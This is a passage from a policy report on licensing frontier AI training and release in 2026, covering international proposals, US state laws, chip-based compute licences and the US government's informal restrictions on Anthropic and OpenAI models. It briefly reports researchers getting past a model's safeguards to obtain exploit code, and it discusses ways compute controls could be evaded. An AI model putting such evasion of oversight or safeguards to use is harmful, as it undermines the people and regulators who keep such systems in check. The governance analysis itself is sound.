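The best argument for private examiners is that they can hire specialists quickly and pay them well. This would partly address an objection from the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks predicts long queues for testing and approval that would handicap the United States against China. More examiners would shorten the queues. One team that needs 30 days per model can review about 12 a year, so if companies submit 20, eight are left over in the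 first year. Two teams could review all 20. More examiners wouldn't resolve his concern about China, though, because Chinese companies might have no equivalent duty.

An American body would also give the United States a veto over any company that wants American customers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* finds little reason for foreign developers to submit to such a body, apart from access to the American market. It also reports that China has called for a global organisation open to all countries.

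### What leaders asked for in 2026

Sam Altman of OpenAI put more emphasis on an international body. In May, The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported a US-led body that included China. Altman's article in the Financial Times on 1 July called for a US-led forum to set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says the forum would certify both countries and companies. That would combine the IAIO's method with direct approval of firms, and the reward for compliance would be mainly access to American technology. A government could reasonably worry that the United States would withhold that access in an unrelated dispute.

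On 22 September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release, with assessment by qualified outside experts. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed agreed thresholds. They did not ask for licences. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore among the signatories. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign, although the British prime minister said that week he wanted to broker a global agreement.

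Meanwhile, the United States and China agreed in September to a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). The two countries had also agreed to create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

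President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

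The table applies these proposals and agreements to the example company.

| Proposal or agreement | Permission to train | Requirement before release |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | None | Third-party tests; the government may block the model |
| Hassabis, July | None | Voluntary review, then a compulsory pass for the American market |
| Altman, July | None reported | Standards from an international forum |
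| 21 countries and the European Commission, September | None | Compulsory testing and outside assessment |
| United States and China, by late November | None | None; the governments would exchange testing methods |

Even if governments adopted everything in the table, nobody could refuse the company's 48-week run before it began. The common ground in 2026 was testing before release, and Hassabis's plan was the only one that clearly led to a licence.

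Trump's position also rules out, for now, any arrangement that needs an American signature. Certification could begin without one if the 21 signatories agreed on common tests and admitted only models from countries whose regulators apply them. That would give American and Chinese companies a commercial reason to comply. The signatories also have some influence over hardware, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the largest frontier developers are in the United States and China, so the signatories would mostly be deciding whether to admit models already trained elsewhere.

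## How national law would carry out an international scheme

A treaty wouldn't by itself require a company to apply for a licence. Most treaties bind only the states that join them, so the example company can lawfully train without a licence until a national law forbids it. In Britain, for instance, a treaty doesn't change anyone's legal duties within the country until Parliament passes an act. The European Union is unusual because its regulations, including the AI Act, bind companies directly in all 27 member states.

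The Chemical Weapons Convention is a typical example of how countries carry out a treaty through national law. It requires each member to ban the prohibited activities on its territory, apply the ban to its citizens abroad, and set up a national authority. The United States joined in April 1997 but didn't pass the necessary law until October 1998. For those 18 months, it was committed to inspections that it couldn't fully require its chemical companies to accept. The example company could finish its 48-week run during a delay that long.

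### From treaty to permit

Countries first need common definitions. California, New York and Illinois have come close without a treaty. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and place most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes a common template.

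State laws based on the same template could still diverge. Under the act reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, and the other two states don't have to adopt the same changes. A treaty could keep the definitions in an annex that its technical body revises, with each national law referring to the latest version. In a country whose constitution doesn't let a foreign body change its criminal law, the regulator would have to adopt each revision itself.

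A national statute has to prohibit starting a covered training run without permission and name the regulator that can grant it. ControlAI proposes turning the existing AI safety institutes into these regulators, with powers to cancel licences, delete AI systems and pursue criminal cases. The regulator also needs the power to enter a data centre, read its records and order a run to stop. Penalties have to outweigh what a company could gain by training illegally.

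Drafters could easily forget to let officials send incident reports abroad. The reports may contain many trade secrets, so without that permission officials might break their own country's law by sending one to a treaty body. California and Illinois name the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as permitted recipients. New York allows "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones, though the act doesn't mention them.

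Finally, countries have to recognise one another's decisions, or a company will repeat the same tests in every market. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) already has a version of this. If a federal law has equivalent requirements, a developer can declare that it will follow that law instead, and any breach of the federal law then counts as a breach of the Illinois act. Illinois keeps its power to punish, which should make recognition easier to accept. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would accept a developer's agreement to follow the EU's safety requirements as a way to avoid liability for critical harms, but not as grounds for a licence.

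### What existing laws require

California's act took effect first, in January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's follows in January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Illinois act takes effect the same day, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The table compares these three acts with the EU's AI Act and China's Interim Measures for generative AI services. The New York entry is based on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

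| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, which creates a presumption of systemic risk | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it; test the model; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
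| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each release; report critical incidents within 15 days; send regular summaries of risks from internal use | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California, but with 72 hours to report incidents; file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to file |
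| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Similar to New York, but with a yearly statement and a yearly independent audit | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Same as New York |
| China's Interim Measures | A public generative AI service that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, whatever its compute | Security assessment; filing of the algorithm; rules on training data and content | August 2023 | Penalties under laws on cybersecurity and data, or else warnings and possible suspension of the service |

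None of these laws requires permission before training. New York and Illinois come closest, because a large developer may not develop a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and need not describe the model. Neither act gives officials grounds to refuse a complete statement, so the requirement is registration rather than licensing. In both states a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, so a rich newcomer could arguably begin its first large run before it had to file.

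China's rule formally requires a filing, but officials examine the service before they accept it. Companies wait for that acceptance before opening the service to the public, so in practice the filing works as a licence for release. The rule doesn't apply to research and development that never reaches the Chinese public.

The example run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP is large enough for the EU's presumption but too small for the American acts. The version with 42 trillion tokens, just over 10^26 FLOP, would come under all three. On 28,000 of the same chips, it would also take 48 weeks. If the company never filed in Illinois, the daily penalties over that time would total $336,000, the cost of running the chips for six hours at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour. Adding a first penalty of $1 million would still leave the total slightly below one day's chip costs. The EU could fine a company with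 a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million, which is much more likely to affect its plans.

### Turning registration into a licence

SB 315 is a good candidate for conversion into a licensing law, since it already has a filing, an audit and a method of recognition. The filing would have to describe the planned run's site, compute, expected capabilities, security and safety case. The act would have to forbid the run until the agency approved it, and state that a lack of response doesn't count as approval. It would also have to cover anyone who *plans* a run above the threshold.

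Lawmakers would have to drop the revenue test, at least for training, because a start-up with $5 billion from investors and no customers can train a model as large as an established firm's. The act also excludes government bodies from its definition of a "person", so a state laboratory could train the same model without filing, which would seriously weaken a treaty meant to reassure rivals.

The agency would need its own inspectors. Under SB 315, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, although the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act's rules on frameworks and reports, so a developer with a dangerous model can still pass.

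Most of these changes need only a few lines of statute. Hiring people who can judge a safety case in the few weeks before a training run would be much harder. In the US, the law would have to be federal, because the constitution doesn't allow states to make treaties. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie wrote in November 2026 that federal bills with mandatory audits and powers to suspend dangerous systems had yet to become law.

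In the EU, the Commission can already evaluate a model, restrict it or have it withdrawn, and may learn of a large training run before it ends. But the AI Act doesn't apply to research and development before a model reaches the market, so requiring a licence for training would mean amending it.

### Regulators that aren't independent

*A Narrow Path* calls for national regulators that are adequately independent of politics, because licensing achieves little if a regulator can't refuse a company that its government favours. These regulators could permanently revoke licences, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies.

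That assumption fits China badly. The Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Science and Technology, which lead on AI, follow the priorities of the state and the Party, and they tend to enforce rules in campaigns. Chinese regulators can be very forceful. In 2020, they halted the share sale of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. But they may do nothing when the leadership wants a Chinese company to win.

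Local governments in China could also obstruct enforcement. Their officials gain from growth and investment, and some regions have their own leading AI companies, such as iFlytek in Anhui. Officials there could delay an inspection or help a company make its safety assessment look better. In the clean-air campaign described earlier, this kind of obstruction eased only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. A company could also split a project into runs below the threshold and do some of them on smuggled chips. That could happen anywhere, but weaker liability and internal oversight make it more likely in China.

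An AI treaty should ask national regulators for competence and verifiable results instead of independence. In China's civil nuclear industry, for example, regulators sit inside Party-led ministries yet work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty could require trained staff, common test methods and records that foreign inspectors can check. The treaty body could also give local officials equipment and training, which would let it see how they work without accusing them of anything.

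This seems a better standard for every country. The American acts don't create independent regulators either. California gives the work to the governor's emergency office, New York to an office within its financial regulator, and Illinois to its emergency management agency. But the nuclear example has a serious limit, because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civil facilities to open to international inspection. An AI treaty on those terms would let it exclude its most advanced data centre. Verification also won't keep a government in a treaty that no longer serves it. China will have less to lose by leaving as it makes more of its own advanced chips, and the United States is already in a strong position to leave.

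### Licences that a chip checks

Some researchers would build enforcement into the hardware, so that less depends on officials. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital licence that unlocks a set amount of computation. A meter on the chip measures how much has been used, for instance in clock cycles. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows or shuts down until its operator gets another licence.

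Each licence carries the issuer's cryptographic signature, which the chip checks against a key in its memory, so the operator can't forge one. Each licence also has a serial number and identifies a single chip. The chip rejects licences for other chips and licences it has already used.

In the example run, each of the ten thousand chips does about 7.5 × 10^19 operations a week. With weekly allowances, the regulator would issue 10,000 licences every week. If the regulator were alarmed by a checkpoint, it could withhold the next batch, and the run would stop within a week. Daily allowances would stop the run within a day, but the regulator would have to issue 3.36 million licences over 48 weeks, and a fault in its system could idle the whole data centre. When OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026, staff halted the run by hand in a little over two hours. Even daily licences would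 therefore be too slow to replace an emergency stop, though they could serve as a backstop.

Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* calls the outside party that controls such chips a "governor". The governor could also switch off chips that leave an approved location, limit which chips can connect to each other, and cap a model's speed. It could meter the use of a finished model and turn the model off by withholding permission.

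The meter counts operations but does not record their purpose, so a company with an allowance for serving customers could use it for training. O'Gara and colleagues suggest metering several things, including traffic between chips, but a large model can produce heavy traffic in ordinary use too.

Parts of such a system already exist. Intel sells licences that unlock features of its processors, many computers check the signature on their basic software before they start, and modern AI chips already track many of the quantities that a meter would need. No government uses such a system to license AI training. *Keep the Future Human* claims that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version, while O'Gara and colleagues call research on AI licensing hardware "nascent". Both could be right, because a first version might restrain a company that fears getting caught but not a state,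 which could take the chips apart in its own laboratory.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect that commercial security designs would often be too weak for high-stakes checks between states. An international body would have to agree on a trusted design, oversee production and keep a register of chips made without it. Rival blocs could each supply a security processor, and a chip would lock if the two disagreed. Aarne and Petrie think these protections would still be viable if their cost rose from 5% to 10%. They advise against letting one bloc design the only processor for the other's chips, because a hidden flaw in the licensing mechanism could let that bloc shut the chips down.

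Chip licences still require a regulator to read the safety case and decide whether to issue the next allowance, and a captured regulator could keep issuing allowances.

### One run in three countries

Suppose the company has its headquarters in Canada, trains in a rented data centre in Brazil and releases the model in Germany. If it does no business in the United States or China, only the EU's law in the table applies. The company would have to notify the Commission that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission couldn't forbid the run.

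Existing proposals point to different authorities for the training licence. The Future of Life Institute would use the country with jurisdiction over the developer, here presumably Canada. Keep the Future Human puts the duty to collect compute reports on the places where training happens, which would mean Brazil. Brazil is the better choice for the run itself, because only its officials can enter the data centre and cut the power. But they can't easily examine managers and research records in Canada. The most workable division gives each country the part it can inspect:

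| Permission | Authority | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Standing licence for the developer | Canada | Management, security, past conduct and total compute in all countries |
| Data centre and training run | Brazil | The site, the safety case, containment and checkpoint tests |
| Internal use by staff in Canada | Canada | Test results, access and monitoring |
| Release in Germany | European Commission | Evidence of safety for public use in the EU |

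The table has no row for Germany's national regulator because the AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models. Other countries would decide whether a model could be released in their own markets.

The permissions should depend on one another. Brazil would approve the run only if the company had a valid Canadian licence, and would have to stop the run if Canada suspended that licence. To avoid repeating work, Brazil could accept Canada's findings on staff and management. The Commission could likewise accept Brazil's test results while setting its own conditions for release.

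If the checkpoint in week 24 completes the simulated attack, Brazil imposes stricter security the same day and tells Canada, the Commission and the treaty body. If the Commission later refuses release, the company can't sell the model in Germany but may still use it under its Canadian licence. Copying the finished weights from Brazil to Canada also exposes them to theft there, so Canada should approve the new storage before the transfer.

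The division fails if the company moves the training run to a country outside the treaty. Canada could forbid its companies to train abroad without an equivalent licence, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to apply its bans to their citizens overseas. A determined company could then move its headquarters too. Treaty members could still deny it chips and customers, and the certification of states would matter most in that case.

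## The informal licensing of US models in 2026

The United States has no law that requires a licence for a frontier model, but between April and July 2026 its government came to decide who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and when. The episode is a useful test of how government approval works when no statute sets the criteria, the deadlines or the company's rights.

### From an objection to an order

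Informal licensing began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. About 50 organisations had access in late April, and Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 more. The White House opposed the plan, as Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. One reason was security. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, officials also thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint" (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)). A licensing statute would settle whether officials may count a company's capacity against it, but Anthropic had no such rule to cite.

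President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June, after it was postponed in May and the proposed review period was cut from 90 days to 30. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of cyber capability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but the disclaimer applies only to the section that contains it, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws.

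The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. At 5:21 pm on 12 June the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

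On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5. He removed the requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, and that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement.

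On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 government-approved organisations, as the government had requested (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). The administration cleared a broad release 12 days later, on 8 July.

### Was it a licence?

The test, as before, is whether a company may proceed when the authority doesn't answer.

| Episode | Could the company lawfully proceed without approval? | Conditions | Approved users |
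|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Apparently yes | None made public | About 50 organisations; the White House opposed 70 more |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12–30 June | Not where foreign nationals had access | Joint work on protocols; reports of malicious activity | Trusted partners, from 26 June |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June–8 July | Apparently yes | Limited preview | About 20 organisations |
| Framework, from August | Yes | Security terms for the review | Partners chosen with the government |

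Only the export controls clearly pass this test. Even they required a licence for foreign access, not for release itself, although Anthropic couldn't separate the two.

No law required OpenAI to wait for approval to release GPT-5.6 widely, and the company called its decision to wait voluntary. How voluntary it was depends on what OpenAI thought would happen if it refused. According to The Information, Sam Altman told staff that the limited preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, which suggests that he expected a refusal to delay the release further. He had also just seen a competitor lose its two newest products overnight.

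Informal permission also continued after the formal licence requirement ended. On 30 June, after that requirement was gone, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's continuing talks with the government about access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

### The missing safeguards

Companies can't prepare for the NSA's threshold because it is classified. As Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, they can only learn whether a model is covered by approaching the government. The administration finished the wider framework in August but didn't publish it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" (Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026)). Companies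 at the August briefing couldn't photograph the document and had to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

The government had no deadline for a decision either. The executive order's 30-day limit applies to the government's early access before a model goes to trusted partners, and the order sets no time limit for approving a wider release. The actual waits of 18 and 12 days were short for a safety review, but neither company could have planned around them. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes compulsory federal evaluation for the most capable models. Developers could go ahead with a release if the evaluators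 missed a statutory deadline, which would prevent open-ended delays, but the evaluators couldn't block a release, so the system would no longer be a form of licensing.

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no specifics, and officials described the evidence only verbally. The government didn't publish the letter, so other companies couldn't use it to learn what to avoid.

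The executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Anthropic disputed the export controls publicly but negotiated its way out of them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a customer with employees in Canada, who argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority.

That argument had some force. Mayer Brown calls it novel both to treat a model itself as a controlled item and to treat remote use of a model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software, without a transfer of technology or source code, was not an export. But the order lasted 18 days, which left a court little time to decide whether it was lawful.

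### Who could use the models

The order created tiers of people, whereas the proposals in earlier sections create tiers of systems or developers. Access to Anthropic's two models changed as follows:

| Group | 9–12 June | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved American organisations | Fable 5; Mythos 5 for selected partners | Neither | Mythos 5 | Both |
| Their foreign employees | Same as their employer | Neither; licence required | Mythos 5 | Both |
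| American public | Fable 5 | Neither, though no ban applied to them | Neither | Fable 5 |
| Foreign public | Fable 5 | Neither; licence required | Neither; licence required | Fable 5 |

For four days, foreign engineers at approved American companies could use Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, while ordinary Americans couldn't use Fable 5, the safer one. This happened because Lutnick had exempted only Mythos 5, and Anthropic still had no way to offer Fable 5 to Americans alone.

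The August framework leaves out open models, so a developer could, in principle, avoid review by releasing its model openly, even though an open release is the hardest kind to reverse.

The informal licensing had little effect on training. The ban on Anthropic's foreign employees may have slowed some internal research, and the framework allows developers to consult the government about models still in development. But the example company could have completed its 48-week run without asking anyone for permission. If the model completed the simulated attack in six of ten attempts, the company could still have kept using it internally.

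### Was the government right to step in?

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its products back. If the results were accurate, a foreign intelligence service could still get the capabilities described in the report elsewhere, despite the order.

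Officials didn't have those results on 12 June. They knew that a model released to the public three days earlier was built on the same base as one of the best hacking tools in existence, and they had a report that its safeguards had failed. Suspending access while they checked was defensible, but the scope is harder to defend. Mayer Brown accepts that there was a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person.

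The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, makes the broadest criticism in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that no single step amounted to a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together created one without explicit authority from Congress. It warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back a competitor of a company in which his family had invested.

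There is no evidence that either happened. But Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which, according to Thomas and colleagues, had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that act without human control. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports speculation that the government was singling the company out, and notes that public guidance on the threat could end the speculation. Officials therefore have a practical reason to publish their reasons even when they are acting in good faith.

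The licensing charge seems to me to describe accurately what happened to GPT-5.6. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" (Fortune (2026)). The charge of overreach is harder to judge because it depends on contested readings of export law.

### Audits without a regulator

In September the administration tried a lighter approach, a one-page White House accord signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to act on the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal means of enforcing it.

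Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path toward a self-regulation standard and "in many ways a positive step", but warns that it leaves questions unanswered. The June events help his case. An auditor can examine a company's controls without giving any politician a veto over its products, and the accord covers training, which the government's own reviews mostly did not.

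Suppose the example company signs the accord, and its auditor reports in week 24 that the emergency stop doesn't work. The board committee is supposed to have the fault repaired. If the committee decides to wait until the run ends in week 48, the auditor can object, but the accord gives no official the power to stop the run. The accord would probably help most at companies that already want to find their own mistakes.

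The accord was also slow to take effect. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Their board committees will "aim" to meet by the same date. The January deadline is four months after the signing, and most of the example run would fit into eight months.

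### What Congress could add

Several bills would write parts of this arrangement into law. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would place oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework, a change from a threshold set by the NSA. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote access to items already covered by export rules. Mayer Brown observes that the bill implies the department doesn't yet have this power, though Lutnick assumed in his letter that it did. A bipartisan discussion draft from June would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws (Pillsbury).

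Giving the department clearer authority over remote access would make another order like June's easier to defend in court, but it wouldn't by itself protect companies or users. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override. The center describes two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of this.

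A simple first step would be to make emergency orders expire after 14 days unless the department published its reasons. Under that rule, the June order would have come up for renewal on 26 June, the day Lutnick granted the first exemptions. The government could still have acted within hours, and it would have had two weeks to explain the order publicly, with secret details removed.

### Lessons for an international scheme

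Speed is the best thing about the export controls. The models went offline the day the letter arrived, and few treaty bodies could act that quickly. An international scheme could use national export law to take models offline in an emergency while its own members investigate.

The brake worked because one American company controlled access to both models. It would be much less effective against published weights or a model hosted in China. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, of the consultancy Monument Advocacy, as saying that the August framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese open models.

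Export control also sorts people by nationality, although the danger depends on who they are and what they want to do. A nurse in Ottawa was in the same tier as a military hacker in Moscow. Under jurisdictional certification, Canada could have secured better treatment for its residents by regulating AI well, but the June order offered no such route. Foreign users received no notice or hearing, and their governments had no right to see the evidence. An international scheme that relied on American export law would therefore need at least a duty to give reasons to the affected states and a body outside the US government that could review those reasons. Otherwise, other countries would be agreeing to a system in which their access could end without notice, as it did on the evening of Friday 12 June.

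## Graduated rules in biosafety, nuclear safeguards and banking

The American order of June 2026 relied on a letter that the government never published. By contrast, regulators of dangerous pathogens, nuclear material and very large banks publish their tiers and have had years to learn where those tiers fail. Designers of AI licensing borrow from all three systems. The systems can be compared by what they classify, what determines the tier, who decides, which duties increase with each tier, and how well they have worked.

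### Germs and laboratories

Biosafety has two rankings that are easy to confuse. One of them, the risk group, ranks organisms. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) defines four risk groups. Group 1 organisms don't cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 organisms cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Group 3 organisms can kill the person they infect but pose a low risk to the community. Group 4 organisms endanger the community as well, and there is usually no vaccine or treatment for them.

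Biosafety levels rank laboratories by the containment they provide. The table uses the American definitions from *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

| Level | Suitable for | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-understood agents that don't consistently make healthy adults ill | Coat, gloves and eye protection; work on an open bench |
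| 2 | Moderate-risk agents that can infect people who swallow or inhale them or get them on their skin | The same, plus a safety cabinet for work that causes splashes or aerosols |
| 3 | Agents that may spread through the air and cause potentially lethal disease | A safety cabinet for all work; sometimes respirators |
| 4 | Agents with a high risk of airborne spread and no vaccine or treatment | An airtight laboratory with filtered exhaust; often a full-body suit |

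The containment level depends on an assessment of the planned work, and the organism's risk group is only one part of that assessment. The World Health Organization made this explicit in the 2020 edition of its laboratory manual, which replaced a fixed match between risk group and containment level with a choice of measures. According to ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, every laboratory must meet core requirements, and a risk assessment decides whether it also needs heightened measures or maximum containment. WHO gives the example of COVID-19, for which people run rapid tests outside any laboratory, while growing the virus calls for much stronger containment.

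In the United States, the institution that wants to do the work usually makes that assessment. The national manual on biosafety levels is advisory. A second set of guidelines binds institutions that receive money from the National Institutes of Health for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* finds that federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research.

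The exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates a list of organisms and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. A laboratory must register with the government before possessing anything on the list, and the government screens the people who will have access. Officials then inspect the laboratory and monitor its inventory, and violations carry legal penalties. The law calls this registration, but it is a licence in the sense used here because the laboratory can't begin until officials issue a certificate. A subset called Tier 1, which includes Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, is subject to stricter rules on security and staff.

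The United States therefore has a flexible ranking with little legal force and a less flexible list that is legally binding. A list is easy to enforce because an organism is either on it or not, but no list could have included the virus that causes COVID-19 when it appeared in 2019. Funders can partly fill this gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, proposes in its *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* that funders screen proposals quickly and examine the risky ones in detail. Work on an agent whose ability to cause widespread harm is unknown would get the detailed review by default. Before starting, researchers would also need a plan for pausing the work if they find something unexpectedly dangerous. The default review and the pause plan both resemble the provisional tier for AI training runs described earlier. However, a company that pays for its own research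 does not have to follow a funder's rules.

### No international licence for the most dangerous laboratories

No international body licenses biosafety level 4 laboratories, and nobody is sure how many there are. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* counted 69 in 27 countries, with 51 operating and the rest planned or under construction. Garbuglia and colleagues cite another study that found 110 in 34 countries and a WHO figure of 43. They report that there is no comprehensive international registry, binding system of oversight or common certification scheme. Australia and Singapore certify their own high-containment facilities, and other countries use other arrangements. ISO 35001, an international standard for managing biological risk, has existed since 2019, but adoption is mostly voluntary.

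National rules vary widely. King's College London scored the 27 countries on their laws and found that 21 did well on biosafety, which concerns accidents, but only 12 did well on biosecurity, which concerns theft and misuse. Only Canada scored high on oversight of research that others could use to cause harm. Joining international groups didn't guarantee good domestic law. Saudi Arabia, which was planning a level 4 laboratory, scored 9 out of 14 for international engagement and 1 out of 20 for biosafety.

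Assessors can disagree about the same country's biosafety rules. King's College London gave Japan 19 out of 20 for biosafety. GAO compared the guidance of ten G20 members with ten components of American practice, and according to CIDRAP's *Federal report* (2026), Japan's matched none of them, while Canada's matched all ten. The two studies assessed different things, and GAO may not have had every relevant document. Still, an international body that certified regulators would face the same problem. Neither study measured whether countries enforce their rules.

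The record on accidents is also incomplete, because most laboratories have no duty to report them. One study that Garbuglia and colleagues cite found 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021 and attributed 69% of them to mistakes in procedure. Most escapes involved Risk Group 3 organisms and few involved Risk Group 4. Far fewer laboratories handle group 4 organisms, so this doesn't show that biosafety level 4 works better.

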